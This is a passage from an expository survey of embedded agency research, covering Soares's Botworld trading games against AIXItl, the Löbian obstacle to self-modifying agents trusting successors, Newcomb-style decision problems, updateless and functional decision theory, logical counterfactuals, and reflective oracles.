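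Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. AIXI's definition includes a rule for choosing actions, whereas this model defines the best program only as the one that does best. Wyeth has added that when the policy is no longer the main thing to design, the result may be less an agent than a tool for a particular task. Orseau and Ring presented their equation as an exact statement of the goal of people who try to build general AI. This is compatible with Wyeth and Hutter's doubt, because the equation describes what to look for but gives no method for finding it.

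### A trade that depends on a register

Researchers at MIRI created *Botworld* as a simple world for testing such agents. Its robots move around a grid, carry items and run programs on small computers that are part of the grid, so other robots can inspect them. Botworld was not meant to be realistic. *Exploring Botworld* describes it as an explanatory tool that MIRI had no plans to develop further.

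In 2014 Soares used Botworld to argue that AIXI*tl*, once it runs inside the world, is not superior to every other agent with the same limits. His game has two cells and lasts five steps. The player's robot starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the total value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end.

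Omega is willing to trade its cargo for the robot's, but it wants proof that the robot will keep its side of the bargain. It does not try to simulate the robot's enormous program. Instead, it reads the first eight registers of the robot's memory. Registers 0, 1 and 2 hold the current program, the input and the output. Omega has exact requirements for the other five:

| Register | Required contents |
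|---|---|
| 3 | nothing |
| 4 | the command to drop the cargo |
| 5 | a loop that waits for the next step and then runs register 6 |
| 6 | a program that copies register 4 to the output and then runs register 7 |
| 7 | another waiting loop, followed by any program at all |

A robot with these register contents will drop its cargo on the next step, whatever it would otherwise prefer. To win, the robot moves right, prepares its registers for inspection, drops its $1 on the third step while Omega drops its $100, picks up the $100 on the fourth, and returns home on the fifth. Soares wrote a short program by hand that does this.

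AIXI*tl* cannot do it, even if the game repeats forever and the robot keeps its memory between rounds. It controls only the output register, and its own code occupies the registers that Omega wants to see changed. It can output the command to drop the cargo at the right moment, but by then Omega has already refused to trade. It can correctly learn that Omega keeps the $100 whatever it outputs, so the failure is not due to wrong predictions.

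Soares considered connecting AIXI*tl*'s output to its program registers, which would let it write the required contents. The program in register 6 would then make the next move, but AIXI*tl*'s formula is defined as if AIXI*tl* would still make it. AIXI*tl* cannot represent an action that puts a different program in charge of its later actions. Soares pointed out that the theorems about AIXI*tl* no longer apply to such a machine after its first step, and that there is no guarantee its replacement would even have a model of the environment.

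Omega can respond to a robot's computation without reading its code. In another of Soares's games, the robot and Omega get 2 each if they cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats its processor. Omega therefore defects whenever the robot heats up, which leaves each with 1. A sensible robot would stop calculating and take the 2, but AIXI*tl* cannot choose to think less, as in Soares's game with the thermometer. One commenter suggested that the robot could instead run hot all the time and still cooperate in most rounds, so that its temperature would reveal nothing and Omega might drop its rule. That might work if Omega cares about its own payoff, but not if it is committed to the rule.

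### Is the program at fault, or the wiring?

Some of Soares's readers blamed the way he had installed AIXI*tl*. One argued that every robot needs a component that turns the program's output into movements, and that a bad one can make any program fail. If the component cannot carry out the command "move right", the robot cannot reach the right cell, no matter how intelligent the program is. Soares replied that an embodied AIXI*tl* lacks the superiority Hutter had claimed for it, however one connects it.

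Another reader proposed a better installation. A virtual AIXI*tl* would receive the state of the whole robot as its percept, and its action would be a complete new program for the robot. The robot would back itself up before running that program and reload the backup afterward. The new program could not touch the backup and would have to finish. The reader concluded that a machine running AIXI*tl* can rewrite its code after all. The rules of the trading game seem to allow this, because Omega inspects only eight registers and ignores what runs after the trade. But the arrangement works by protecting an unchanging copy of AIXI*tl*. The reader acknowledged that this copy has no control over the backup, which an Omega with stricter demands might forbid, and does not understand that it can die.

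Mennen expected that a machine able to write directly to its own code would almost immediately replace itself with something useless, because it would start without a good model of self-modification. In Mennen's view, any agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its environment has this problem. Soares's hand-written program wins because its author knew the rules. Mennen's argument is fair for the first few rounds, but it does not explain why AIXI*tl* still fails after unlimited practice.

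The longest exchange was about learning. A commenter who had objected to MIRI's earlier posts agreed with Soares's criticisms and disputed only the claim that Solomonoff induction cannot learn the relevant facts. Soares said the essay made no such claim. He proposed as common ground that an inductor inside a universe cannot find a perfect model of that universe but can still approximate it very well, and that nobody should expect more.

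Soares thought the remaining problem concerned priors, and he wasn't convinced that they should be based on program length. The commenter then tried to describe a program that fully simulates AIXI's own machine, and found the Cartesian boundary in the attempt. AIXI's choice, not the simulated processor, sets the signal on the output wire, as in Christiano's Model 1. The commenter thanked Soares, but a closer reading of Hutter's formulas later raised new doubts.

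Years later, Wyeth objected that such situations almost never occur in practice, and found even the game about heat far-fetched. Wyeth also noted that AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no code to read, and the argument applies only to particular approximations such as AIXI*tl*. Humans would do no better. If a doctor agreed to treat a patient only when a brain scan showed a certain pattern, most patients could not produce it, because people have no fine control over their neurons. At best, they could direct their attention to certain kinds of thoughts. Wyeth suggested giving an approximation of AIXI the same ability. An inner AIXI would choose which computations an outer program runs and observe the results, so that thoughts became part of its actions and percepts.

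An earlier reader of Soares had made the same comparison with humans, and Soares answered that human failure is no reason to stop caring about a problem. Programs are also much easier to copy and inspect than brains, so machines may face such tests more often than people. Wyeth's inner AIXI would still follow a fixed rule, but it could decide to spend less effort on a calculation, which is what the game about heat requires. Against adversaries who read an agent's code, Wyeth recommended security and cryptography instead of a new theory of agents.

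### Why a machine cannot trust its equal

An agent that can rewrite itself has to decide which rewrites to accept. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, accepts a rewrite only after proving that it is useful. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an agent of this kind could approve a successor like itself, which could approve another, and so on. They wanted the agent to approve a successor without predicting each of its moves, since a fully predictable successor would be little improvement.

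*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines the question in a simplified version of Orseau and Ring's framework. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component. This component may propose another action, but it must supply a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the default if it is not. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

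Suppose the proposed action is to build a successor with the same design. The agent can read its code and prove that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a valid proof. To conclude that the successor will do well, the agent also needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to accept the general principle "if my axioms prove a statement, that statement is true".

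A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then it already proves φ. The argument has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then φ is true". Gödel's methods make this possible.
2. Suppose *L* is provable. The system can then also prove that *L* is provable, and together these give φ. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *L* is provable, then φ is provable".
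3. Add the principle "if φ is provable, then φ is true". The system now proves "if *L* is provable, then φ is true", which is *L*.
4. Since the system has proved *L*, it can also prove that *L* is provable. By step 3, it proves φ.

A system that accepted the principle for every statement would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that reasons with the standard axioms of set theory cannot use this argument to justify even a harmless rewrite that keeps those axioms.

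Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what goes wrong if the agent trusts itself anyway. Its only goal is that someone presses a button at some point, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is achieved, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The obstacle that prevents good rewrites also stops an agent with the standard axioms from proving that waiting is safe, so that agent presses the button.

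### Partial solutions

One way around Löb's theorem is to use a series of systems, each of which trusts only the one below it. An agent that starts at level 7 can build a successor at level 6, and so on down to level 0. This allows seven rewrites, and each successor can prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an endless chain. In one version, each agent reasons in ordinary arithmetic and trusts generation *n* + 1 provided that *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The agent can check this condition for any particular *n* but cannot prove it for all *n*, which keeps it from trusting itself. As a side effect, it believes that set theory is inconsistent.

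Fallenstein and Soares preferred an endless series of systems that prove only true statements. Each system trusts the next about claims that a computer could check up to any given time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world in the first *t* steps". This works for an agent whose utility is a discounted sum over time, if the agent can compute all the terms, but they did not consider the problem solved.

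The Gödel machine also faces the Löbian obstacle, along with a stranger difficulty. Before it rewrites itself, it must prove that the rewrite is better than keeping its present code. But it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the machine might accept a faulty proof for any action, including, by chance, the best one. Since it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

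These agents depend on formal proof, while most real decisions depend on probabilities. Using probabilities instead doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. Christiano and others designed a probabilistic logic to get around Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein showed that it leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but did not show that such agents would approve their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

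Wyeth agrees that AIXI is not a model of self-improving AI, but does not think trust between successive versions is the main obstacle to safety, because people would first have to build even one slightly superhuman agent that shares their values, and proofs about its descendants would not help with that. MIRI's researchers later listed the problem of building a trustworthy successor, which they called robust delegation, as one of the four parts of embedded agency.

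### What depends on the boundary

Soares's games depend on the boundary because Omega reacts to the robot's registers or temperature, which are not among AIXI*tl*'s actions. Designers can add such properties to the list of actions, as Wyeth proposes, but they would have to know in advance which ones will matter.

The Löbian obstacle would remain without these leaks. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent still receives an observation and chooses an action, and there is a separate probability that the boundary breaks down before the next choice. Setting this probability to zero does not help, because the successor's proofs are as hard to trust as before. Even an agent outside the world would face the obstacle if it had to prove that a helper with the same axioms was safe.

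AIXI never faces this problem, because its future self is AIXI by definition and because it predicts other programs from their outputs instead of proving theorems about them. An embedded agent cannot assume that its future self will be the same, and it lacks the computing power to run a stronger successor in advance. Including the agent among its own hypotheses would not be enough either. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, a later variant that does include itself, but it still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

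## Decision theory: from Newcomb's problem to agents inside the world

Omega, the robot that reads its trading partner's registers, has the same name as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, three decades before AIXI. Philosophers used it to ask how to evaluate an action that someone else has already predicted. Yudkowsky and Dai asked the same question about machines, whose code others can copy and read. Their answers require an agent that can find itself in its own model of the world.

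### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the player to one-box. She has already made her prediction and left.

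Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the contents of the box. An evidential player compares

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

and takes one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The choice cannot change what is in the box, so a causal player gives "full" the same probability *p* either way and compares

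- one-boxing: 1,000,000*p*
- two-boxing: 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. But the predictor foresees this reasoning, so causal players usually find the opaque box empty.

With these amounts, an evidential player one-boxes as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that similar situations are fairly common, such as when employers judge whether an employee is trustworthy. They also cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favored two-boxing and 21.3% favored one-boxing. In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis showed that the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, which Yudkowsky used as an example in 2003, has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

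Evidential reasoning fails in other problems. Suppose that a parasite makes people fond of cats. Half of all people have it, and 80% of those with the parasite pet a kitten when they get the chance, compared with 20% of the others. Petting has a utility of 1 and having the parasite has a utility of −10. An evidential agent treats petting as evidence of infection, so it expects 0.8 × (−10) + 1 = −7 from petting and 0.2 × (−10) = −2 from not petting, and it doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent pets the kitten because petting doesn't cause the infection. Its chance of having the parasite is 50% either way, so it expects −4 from petting and −5 from not petting.

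### Why AIXI behaves causally

In AIXI's formula, the action under consideration doesn't change the programs' weights. If programs with a full box have total weight *w*, AIXI expects 1,000,000*w* from one box and $1,000 more from both, which is the causal player's calculation. (Joint AIXI, which also predicts its own actions, is closer to an evidential agent.)

AIXI may still one-box after some practice. As in the copy game, a short program can treat the action as the cause of the box's contents, here by filling the box after AIXI chooses. This fails if AIXI can look into the box before choosing, because programs read the actions in order, so an earlier percept cannot depend on a later action.

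The framework also excludes some environments altogether, because a program in AIXI's hypothesis class receives the actions AIXI has taken but not its policy. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) shows how much this matters with a game of *n* closed boxes. A predictor knows the probability the agent assigns to choosing each box, and puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/*n*. Suppose there are four boxes and the agent gives itself a 70% chance of choosing the first and 10% for each of the others. The prize is then in the second box, and the agent expects to miss it 90% of the time. Even if it assigns 25% to every box, it expects to miss 75% of the time.

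Hoang proved that every agent with some uncertainty about its own choice faces such a problem. AIXI is exempt from the theorem only because its definition doesn't let rewards depend on how likely it is to choose an action. Hoang considers this restriction unrealistic for an agent inside its world, where someone else might analyze it.

### Three kinds of blackmail

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a scenario in which a researcher can perfectly predict a stock-trading AI's behavior from its source code.

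In the first case, the AI sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a message demanding $100 million if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message describes this procedure. An evidential agent reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it pays. It gets the message 99.6% of the time and expects to lose $100.2 million. An agent that refuses expects to lose only $0.6 million, because refusing doesn't make a scandal more likely.

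A causal agent does badly in the second case. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the AI less than refusing, so a causal agent pays. If it were the kind of agent that refuses, the researcher would not have released the virus.

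A causal agent that foresees this would rewrite itself to refuse. But in the third case, which Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code and bases the prediction on it, so nothing the agent does now can causally affect that prediction. The agent therefore sees no benefit in rewriting itself. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since refusing after the virus is released would cost $50 million more than paying. The ability to rewrite its own code doesn't by itself lead a causal agent to a better decision theory.

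### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory builds on the 2003 principle that identical computations give identical outputs. The agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a certain output wherever that algorithm runs, including in a copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so in 2009 he published a different version, which became known as updateless decision theory.

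In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an agent with source code *S* that receives an input *X* containing all its memories and sensory data. The world is a program *P* that runs *S*. The agent looks for every place where *P* runs *S* on *X*, or runs other code that must give the same result, and chooses the output that makes *P* run the way the agent most prefers. If it doesn't know which program is the real world, it weighs several. Its preferences are about what happens in these programs, as Dai had wanted in 2002.

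One of Dai's examples is counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this has nothing to gain by paying. Dai's agent still considers the tails world, because Omega's prediction there depends on the same output that determines whether the agent pays after heads. It values paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so it pays.

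This agent behaves as if it had learned whenever ordinary learning is useful. Suppose it has to predict the colors of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Its best rule is to predict red with a probability equal to the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 after one red ball is drawn.

Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time. A later version chooses the whole mapping *f* from inputs to outputs before looking at any input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its value as

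$$EU(f)=\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *E* is a possible history of the world, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the best mapping and gives the output it assigns to the current input. In the second blackmail case, the best mapping assigns "refuse" to the input showing that the virus is out, so the agent refuses even when it sees this. Retro blackmail also requires the agent to recognize that the researcher's copy will produce the same mapping.

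### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented a related theory to philosophers. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The paper compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, a working calculator elsewhere will show the same sum. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following this theory therefore considers only two possibilities. Either it takes only the opaque box, which is probably full, or it takes both boxes and the opaque one is probably empty.

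The same agent pets the kitten, because the parasite doesn't model the agent's reasoning and so its presence doesn't depend on the output of the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that causal decision theorists can accept. A causal agent would sign a contract binding it to one-box before the predictor makes her prediction, but it would reject a contract binding it to avoid whatever an illness makes people want.

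Defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, considers a version in which both boxes are transparent. A player who sees the million can be certain of another $1,000 by taking both boxes, so Schwarz considers this rational, even though most people who do it leave with only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the reward depends only on what a player does, not on how the player reasons, and that anyone can choose to take one box. Both sides agree about who gets rich, but they disagree about whether a decision theory should evaluate the choice in front of the player or the procedure that produced it.

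### Where the two lines meet

The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls a causal agent's decision "magic". The agent's model of the world includes the effects of its choice but not the causes, as in dualist theories of free will. AIXI's programs also include the effects of its choices but not the causes. Critics of causal decision theory and critics of the Cartesian boundary were therefore objecting to the same assumption.

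An updateless agent has to find the parts of the world that depend on its algorithm, because its world model has no place marked "my action goes here". In a discussion of Bensinger's posts on naturalized induction, one reader explained how this might solve the anvil problem. When the agent considers dropping an anvil on its computer, it sees that fewer things in the resulting world would depend on its outputs, and it usually prefers to keep its influence. For the same reason, it can see the value of building a faster version of itself.

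Dai thought the theory might make bridge hypotheses unnecessary because facts about what an algorithm outputs have consequences for physical objects, just as Fermat's last theorem implies that no computer will ever find a counterexample to it. An agent that can reason about such consequences in general can use them to make decisions.

Yudkowsky listed what this leaves open:

- which possible universes to consider, and how probable each one is
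- how to recognize a computation equivalent to one's own inside a universe
- how to reason about a world too large to simulate atom by atom
- how an agent made of parts should modify itself

Dai answered that any general AI must be able to handle mathematical uncertainty, so people have to solve that problem anyway, and reducing another problem to it counts as a solution. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had solved it. He also pointed out that the updateless formula still maximizes over mappings from sensory inputs to actions, so someone has to say what counts as an input. Dai proposed a preprocessor that turns sensory data into a standard format, and Yudkowsky responded with his example of the added sensor. The theory still has a version of the boundary around the agent's inputs, although it removes the one around the agent's choice.

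### The five-and-ten problem

Once an agent is part of its world model, it may be able to work out what it will do. *Embedded Agency* shows what can then go wrong, using a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money, and knows its own code and the code of its universe:

- The universe pays 5 if the agent takes the 5, and 10 if it takes the 10.
- The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

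This agent looks like it will take the 10. But consider the statement *P*, "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. In that case *P* is true. The first half is true because the universe pays 5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false.
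3. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves *P* itself. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has proved a true statement, "if I take the 10, I get 0", but the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent's mistake is to read the statement as a description of what would happen if it did. It makes this mistake only if it searches long enough to find the proof, so more thinking makes the problem worse.

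An agent that uses probabilities has a related difficulty. To calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 bill, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the bill, which is zero if it is certain that it won't. AIXI avoids both difficulties because each of its programs computes a payoff for every possible action. The Cartesian boundary lets AIXI work out what would happen if it acted differently, and an agent without the boundary needs another way to do this.

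One remedy is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its action, since a cosmic ray might always flip a bit. But the agent may then assume that it would take the other action only if its circuits were damaged, and avoid that action for this reason. Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns the consequences. This often works, but it shows the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose an employer who can read the applicants' code is hiring a security guard. A guard that steals once at random may escape punishment because the employer couldn't foresee the theft, but the employer would never hire a guard that steals as a rule.

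People take the $10 without difficulty, even if they can't imagine themselves taking the $5. The problem matters because nobody can say exactly what they are doing right. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* does not predict that intelligent machines will pass up the $10.

### Logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation had an output other than its actual one. Soares and Fallenstein tried two ways to define such statements for updateless decision theory.

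The first uses a diagram of causes and effects with an added node for the agent's algorithm. Changing that node changes everything that depends on the algorithm. The diagram is hard to draw because the agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even in another programming language, and decide how changing the node affects an opponent that copies its move only 80% of the time.

The second uses proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks every policy. It adopts the first policy for which it can prove "if I adopt this policy, I get this outcome". The agent doesn't need a diagram, because the proof has to account for its copies wherever they are. In retro blackmail, the agent can prove that refusing leads to no blackmail, so it refuses.

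This order of search also protects the agent in the five-and-ten problem. The agent first looks for a way to get $10. It could prove "if I take the $5, I get $10" only if it could prove that it won't take the $5. But if it found a proof of that conditional, it would take the $5, and its proof system would have proved something false. As long as the system proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent does find a proof that taking the $10 gets it $10, so it takes the $10.

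The protection works only when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose the same procedure has to find the best policy for a simple program that always outputs "Low", where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. It is easy to prove that the program doesn't output "Medium", which implies that if it did, it would get 3. The procedure may therefore select "Medium" as the best policy.

The proof-based agent also needs a halting oracle and cannot handle worlds with random outcomes. Its skill at prediction can even hurt it. In a game Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, two players each write a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

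Soares and Fallenstein concluded that no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals existed, and were not sure that one was possible. If an algorithm produced an output that it logically cannot produce, some laws of logic would have to fail, and it is unclear which. Functional decision theory depends on the same missing theory. It gives clear answers in Newcomb's problem because the setup specifies what depends on the agent's choice, but an agent in the real world would have to work that out.

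### Sequential theories for universal agents

Researchers in universal AI also took up the question. Philosophers had mostly studied single choices, but AIXI acts over a whole lifetime, so Everitt and colleagues extended causal and evidential decision theory to agents that alternate between acting and receiving percepts. In their model, the environment has a hidden state that may influence the agent's actions, as the parasite does.

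"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" describes one causal theory but two evidential ones. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the hidden state. A policy-evidential agent also treats the actions it plans to take later as evidence. If a parasite makes people want to pet kittens, this agent can decide in advance not to pet any, take that as a sign that it is healthy, and skip a visit to the doctor. A causal agent does not treat its planned actions as evidence, so the distinction does not arise.

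Two variants of Newcomb's problem show a drawback of each theory. In the first, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The causal agent signs because it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. Both evidential agents one-box without the contract and expect $990,000. In the second variant, the agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing. The causal agent is indifferent, since it will take both boxes either way. The evidential agents refuse to look because they know they will take both boxes once they have seen the contents.

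Everitt and colleagues judged the theories by whether their agents win. The causal theory does worse in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories do worse in the kitten problem, so neither kind is the final answer. The causal agent's choice can also depend on which uncertainties the modeler puts into the hidden state, and they knew no general rule for choosing these. They added that none of these agents models an environment that contains the agent itself, and that the causal diagrams leave out the logical connection between two copies of a program. They called finding a decision theory without these limitations an important open problem. Hutter was a co-author, which made this agreement with MIRI notable.

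### Wyeth's reply: simulation, and then engineering

Wyeth doubts that there is a single best decision theory. *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* separates three questions: which action is best, which policy is best if others may know it, and which physical machine is best to build. Wyeth regards AIXI as arguably the general solution to the first and sees no general solution to the other two. On this view, causal and evidential decision theorists are often answering different questions.

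Wyeth argues that causal reasoning is usually enough for Newcomb's problem. It is hard to predict what a program will do without running it, so a predictor will normally simulate the player. The player can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the real box. With a 50% chance of each, one-boxing gains ½ × 1,000,000 and loses ½ × 1,000 in expectation. The argument works even if the chance of being the simulation is only about one in a thousand.

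It requires the simulated player to care about money that only the real player will receive. A reward maximizer like AIXI gains nothing from one-boxing if the simulation ends right after its choice. The agent's goals have to concern the world outside its percepts, which returns to Dai's 2002 objection.

A harder test is a predictor that analyzes the agent's code without running it. Suppose a causal agent's program calculates the payoff from each choice with the contents of the opaque box held fixed, and returns the choice with the higher payoff. The predictor can see from the code that two-boxing always comes out $1,000 ahead, so she leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent knows her method, it knows that it is not in a simulation, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A program that reliably takes one box is just as easy to analyze, and it gets $1 million.

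Wyeth accepts that the simulation argument fails here. Wyeth thinks the problem is then one of engineering rather than decision theory, because a predictor who reads code or neurons might reward any pattern for any reason. An agent could use secrecy, which Wyeth recommended as a defense against Soares's Omega, or build a successor that nobody can exploit. Wyeth also agrees that someone designing an agent for a world full of such predictors should make it one-box.

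The engineering answer is convincing for a predictor who pays programs for being written in Java, since no agent could use a theory of choice to expect that. But the predictor in the test reads the code only to find out what the agent will choose, and any program that one-boxes gets the million, however it is written. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it rewards agents for their decision procedure itself, and by that standard this one is fair. Such a predictor is not far-fetched, since programs in the 2014 work on the prisoner's dilemma cooperated by searching for proofs about each other's code. Retro blackmail shows that keeping code secret or building a successor doesn't help against someone who already has the original code, because a causal agent then sees no reason to change.

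The test is also difficult for functional decision theory. A predictor who proves what the agent will choose doesn't run the agent's function, so the agent needs a logical counterfactual to conclude that her proof would have come out differently. Suppose instead that she has only noticed that programs with a certain subroutine tend to two-box, and she leaves the box empty whenever she finds that subroutine. If the agent has the subroutine but would one-box, its choice doesn't affect her prediction, and she is more like the parasite than like a calculator. Real predictors could fall anywhere between these two cases, and the theory has no general rule for where the agent's control over the prediction ends.

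## Reflective oracles and agents that can model each other

The player in Newcomb's problem can take the predictor's accuracy as given, but when two equals play a game, each has to predict the other. Each player's best move depends on the other's, which depends on what the other expects of the first, and so on. AIXI can't fully model an equal, because none of its hypotheses contains another AIXI. In 2015, MIRI researchers constructed a variant whose hypotheses do contain its equals. Follow-up work solved an old problem in game theory.

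### The grain-of-truth problem

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by doing so. These definitions leave open how players who don't know each other's strategies would reach an equilibrium.

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about games that repeat forever. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and plays the best response to its current beliefs. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small, the players almost surely end up close to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

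The condition is hard to meet because the other players also choose best responses. A suitable class of strategies must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class with this property.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example, from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, of a class of strategies that contains the players' best responses whatever their priors are. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One never defects first. A player who expects the other to stop cooperating in round 10 does best to stop in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class.

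Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, removes this property. A player who defected first might now benefit from cooperating again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the enlarged class defects unprovoked and later cooperates again.

Larger classes have their own difficulties. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability. The class of all computable strategies is countable, but the best response to a mixture of them is generally not computable. AIXI has a similar difficulty. Leike and Hutter showed that it is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so two AIXIs are outside each other's hypothesis classes, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

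### Why exact prediction fails

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other's code to predict the other's choice, neither ever finishes.

Even if they could predict each other in some other way, no pair of definite moves would be consistent. If the first player chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails, but then the first predicts that and chooses tails too. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about ordinary machines, not about machines that use the same oracle.

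*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed an oracle that machines can ask about each other and themselves. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

### What a reflective oracle does

A query to the oracle *O* consists of a machine *M*, an input *x* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1. The machine may flip coins and consult *O* itself. The query asks, roughly, whether *M* outputs 1 on input *x* with probability greater than *p*, and *O* answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. The oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

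$$P[M^O(x)=1]>p\;\Rightarrow\;P[O(M,x,p)=1]=1$$

$$P[M^O(x)=0]>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;P[O(M,x,p)=0]=1$$

Here *M*ᴼ is the machine *M* running with this same oracle. When neither condition applies, *O* may give either answer or randomize, and its answers to separate calls are independent.

If *M* always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle has this freedom only when the probability of a 1 is exactly *p*. If *M* sometimes runs forever, the oracle has more freedom. Suppose *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 when *p* is below 0.3 and 0 when *p* is above 0.5. When *p* is between 0.3 and 0.5, the oracle may count the remaining 0.2 toward either output.

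A machine can query the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is 1, or output 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *q*, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

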